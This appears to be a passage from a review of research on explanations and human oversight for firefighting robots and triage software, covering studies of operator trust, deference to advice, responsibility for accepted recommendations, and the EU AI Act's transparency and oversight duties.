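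Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, replaced the bar chart with general rules and found no significant differences. Some of the rules explained the robot's choices poorly. In one message, the robot asked the participant to decide because the sensitivity score was too high, and added that the score exceeds the threshold in 30.77 per cent of such cases. Since this is less than half the cases, a participant who relied on the rule would have expected the robot to decide for itself.

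Explanations can also adapt to the user. Pandeva cites earlier research in which more personalised explanations increased people's satisfaction and trust. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) let operators adapt the display themselves. His robot proposes three places to go next, and the operator picks one. A chart shows the factors behind the robot's best and worst options, and operators can hide the worst options, the scores or the chart's labels. Four people tried the system in person, with a small robot in a room divided by cardboard boxes, and two of them said they hardly used the chart.

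The robot gives high scores to nearby places that are close to doors and victims, following rules that Verhagen based on discussions with firefighters. An expert who had operated firefighting robots watched a video of the robot and suggested that the rules should depend on the task. He said a crew might sometimes map the building before going to the victims. He objected to the robot's priorities, so a chart of accurate distances would not have answered his objection. Verhagen has not yet tested the system on a fire brigade's robot.

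### Triage by health professionals

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Three worked in hospitals, and four had experience of triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. In a simulated pandemic with too few beds, they assigned patients to intensive care, sent them to an ordinary ward or sent them home. Patients got worse while they waited. The professionals first worked alone and then with three kinds of software, always in the same order.

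| Software | What it did | How the professionals responded |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended care for each patient, with reasons and chances of survival | They felt in control, and three of the seven liked this design best |
| Partner | Took the ordinary cases and left the rest to the professional, who could overrule the division | The work felt faster, but most found it hard to keep an overview |
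| Autonomous | Decided every case, and the professional could only watch | All of them found it uncomfortable |

Few of the professionals used the explanations much during the task. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one commented. Some suggested replacing the text with pictures. Afterwards, the professionals rated the adviser's explanations as slightly useful, at 3.4 out of 5 on average, so people's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to whether they will read them when in a hurry.

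When the adviser disagreed with them, many of the professionals changed their decision. They assumed that its advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the software had learned from ten non-experts, who had chosen care for each patient as if there were no shortage of beds. The professionals still reported that they were in control and that their decisions matched their values. A short note on where the advice came from might have helped them more than the reasons for it.

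The partner and the autonomous software followed each professional's values, taken from a questionnaire. Patients scored 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The professional could favour patients by age, profession, sex and whether they had children, and each preference added or subtracted 0.25. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care.

If a professional chose all four preferences, a patient with average symptoms who matched all four would score 3 and go to intensive care, while a severely ill patient who matched none would score 2 and go to the ward. The professional, who answered four separate questions, might not have intended this. The software could show this effect with the message, "On symptoms alone, the other patient would come first."

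The study had only seven participants and used a fixed order, so it can't show which design leads to the best decisions. It is still useful evidence of how professionals behave, because the Delft experiments included no firefighters.

### Who is responsible for accepted advice

If a team leader accepts a robot's advice and a firefighter dies, one view is that the decision was still the leader's, as long as the leader understood the advice and was free to refuse it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) argue in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that adjusting how much a robot decides for itself can keep people in meaningful control. The drone system that waits for the operator to confirm the plan before running anything is a simple way to put this view into practice.

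The opposing view is that the leader takes the blame for a choice the robot shaped. The robot determined which readings to take, which options to mention and when to ask for a decision, while the leader had a minute to decide and no view of the corridor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The leader may also find it harder to defend refusing the recommendation than accepting it, because if the casualty dies, the robot's log will show that it recommended a rescue.

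Supporters of human control set conditions for when a confirmation counts. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a NATO research group's requirement that people be able to make informed choices in time to affect the outcome. The triage professionals believed they met this standard while they were deferring to laypeople, so an operator's feeling of control is weak evidence of an informed choice. When operators are in a hurry, the second view often seems to describe what happens more accurately.

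A leader can still be responsible if they know that the dock is below ground and have time to ask about the air there, but don't ask. But if the robot's model left out the fact that chlorine sinks, or gave too little weight to the crew's safety, the designers are more responsible than the leader. The fire service chose the robot and trained the leader, so it shares responsibility for whether the leader could use the advice properly.

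Investigators could judge a leader's decision to accept a recommendation more fairly if the robot recorded what the leader saw and how long they had to respond. If the record shows only "accepted", investigators can't tell whether the leader made an informed decision or hurriedly tapped the screen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for transparency and human oversight, but Articles 13 and 14 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers emergencies. It includes AI systems intended to:

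- evaluate and classify emergency calls
- dispatch emergency services, including police, firefighters and medical aid, or set priorities for dispatching them
- triage patients in emergency healthcare

The annex doesn't list search-and-rescue or firefighting robots as such, so whether one is covered depends on its intended purpose. The table gives a likely reading of the text.

| What the robot recommends | Does point 5(d) cover it? |
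|---|---|
| Which casualty should get medical care first | Probably, as patient triage |
| Which of two buildings a crew should be sent to first | Probably, as a dispatch priority |
| Whether a crew at the scene should enter a building | Unclear, because this may not count as dispatch |
| Which route a crew should take inside | Probably not |

These duties can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks casualties is unlikely to qualify. A robot can also be high-risk if its AI is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment.

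Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't expressly require a reason with every recommendation. A fire service could learn from the manual that the gas sensor responds slowly in the cold, while the leader at the warehouse sees the recommendation "Use the dock" without any reason for it.

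Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, especially when it gives recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
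- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these articles sets a minimum time for a decision, so a leader could have the authority to override the robot, as Article 14 requires, but too little time to find out whether they should.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes emergency triage and dispatch. Until the duties apply, a fire service that wants these protections would have to ask for them in its contract with the supplier.
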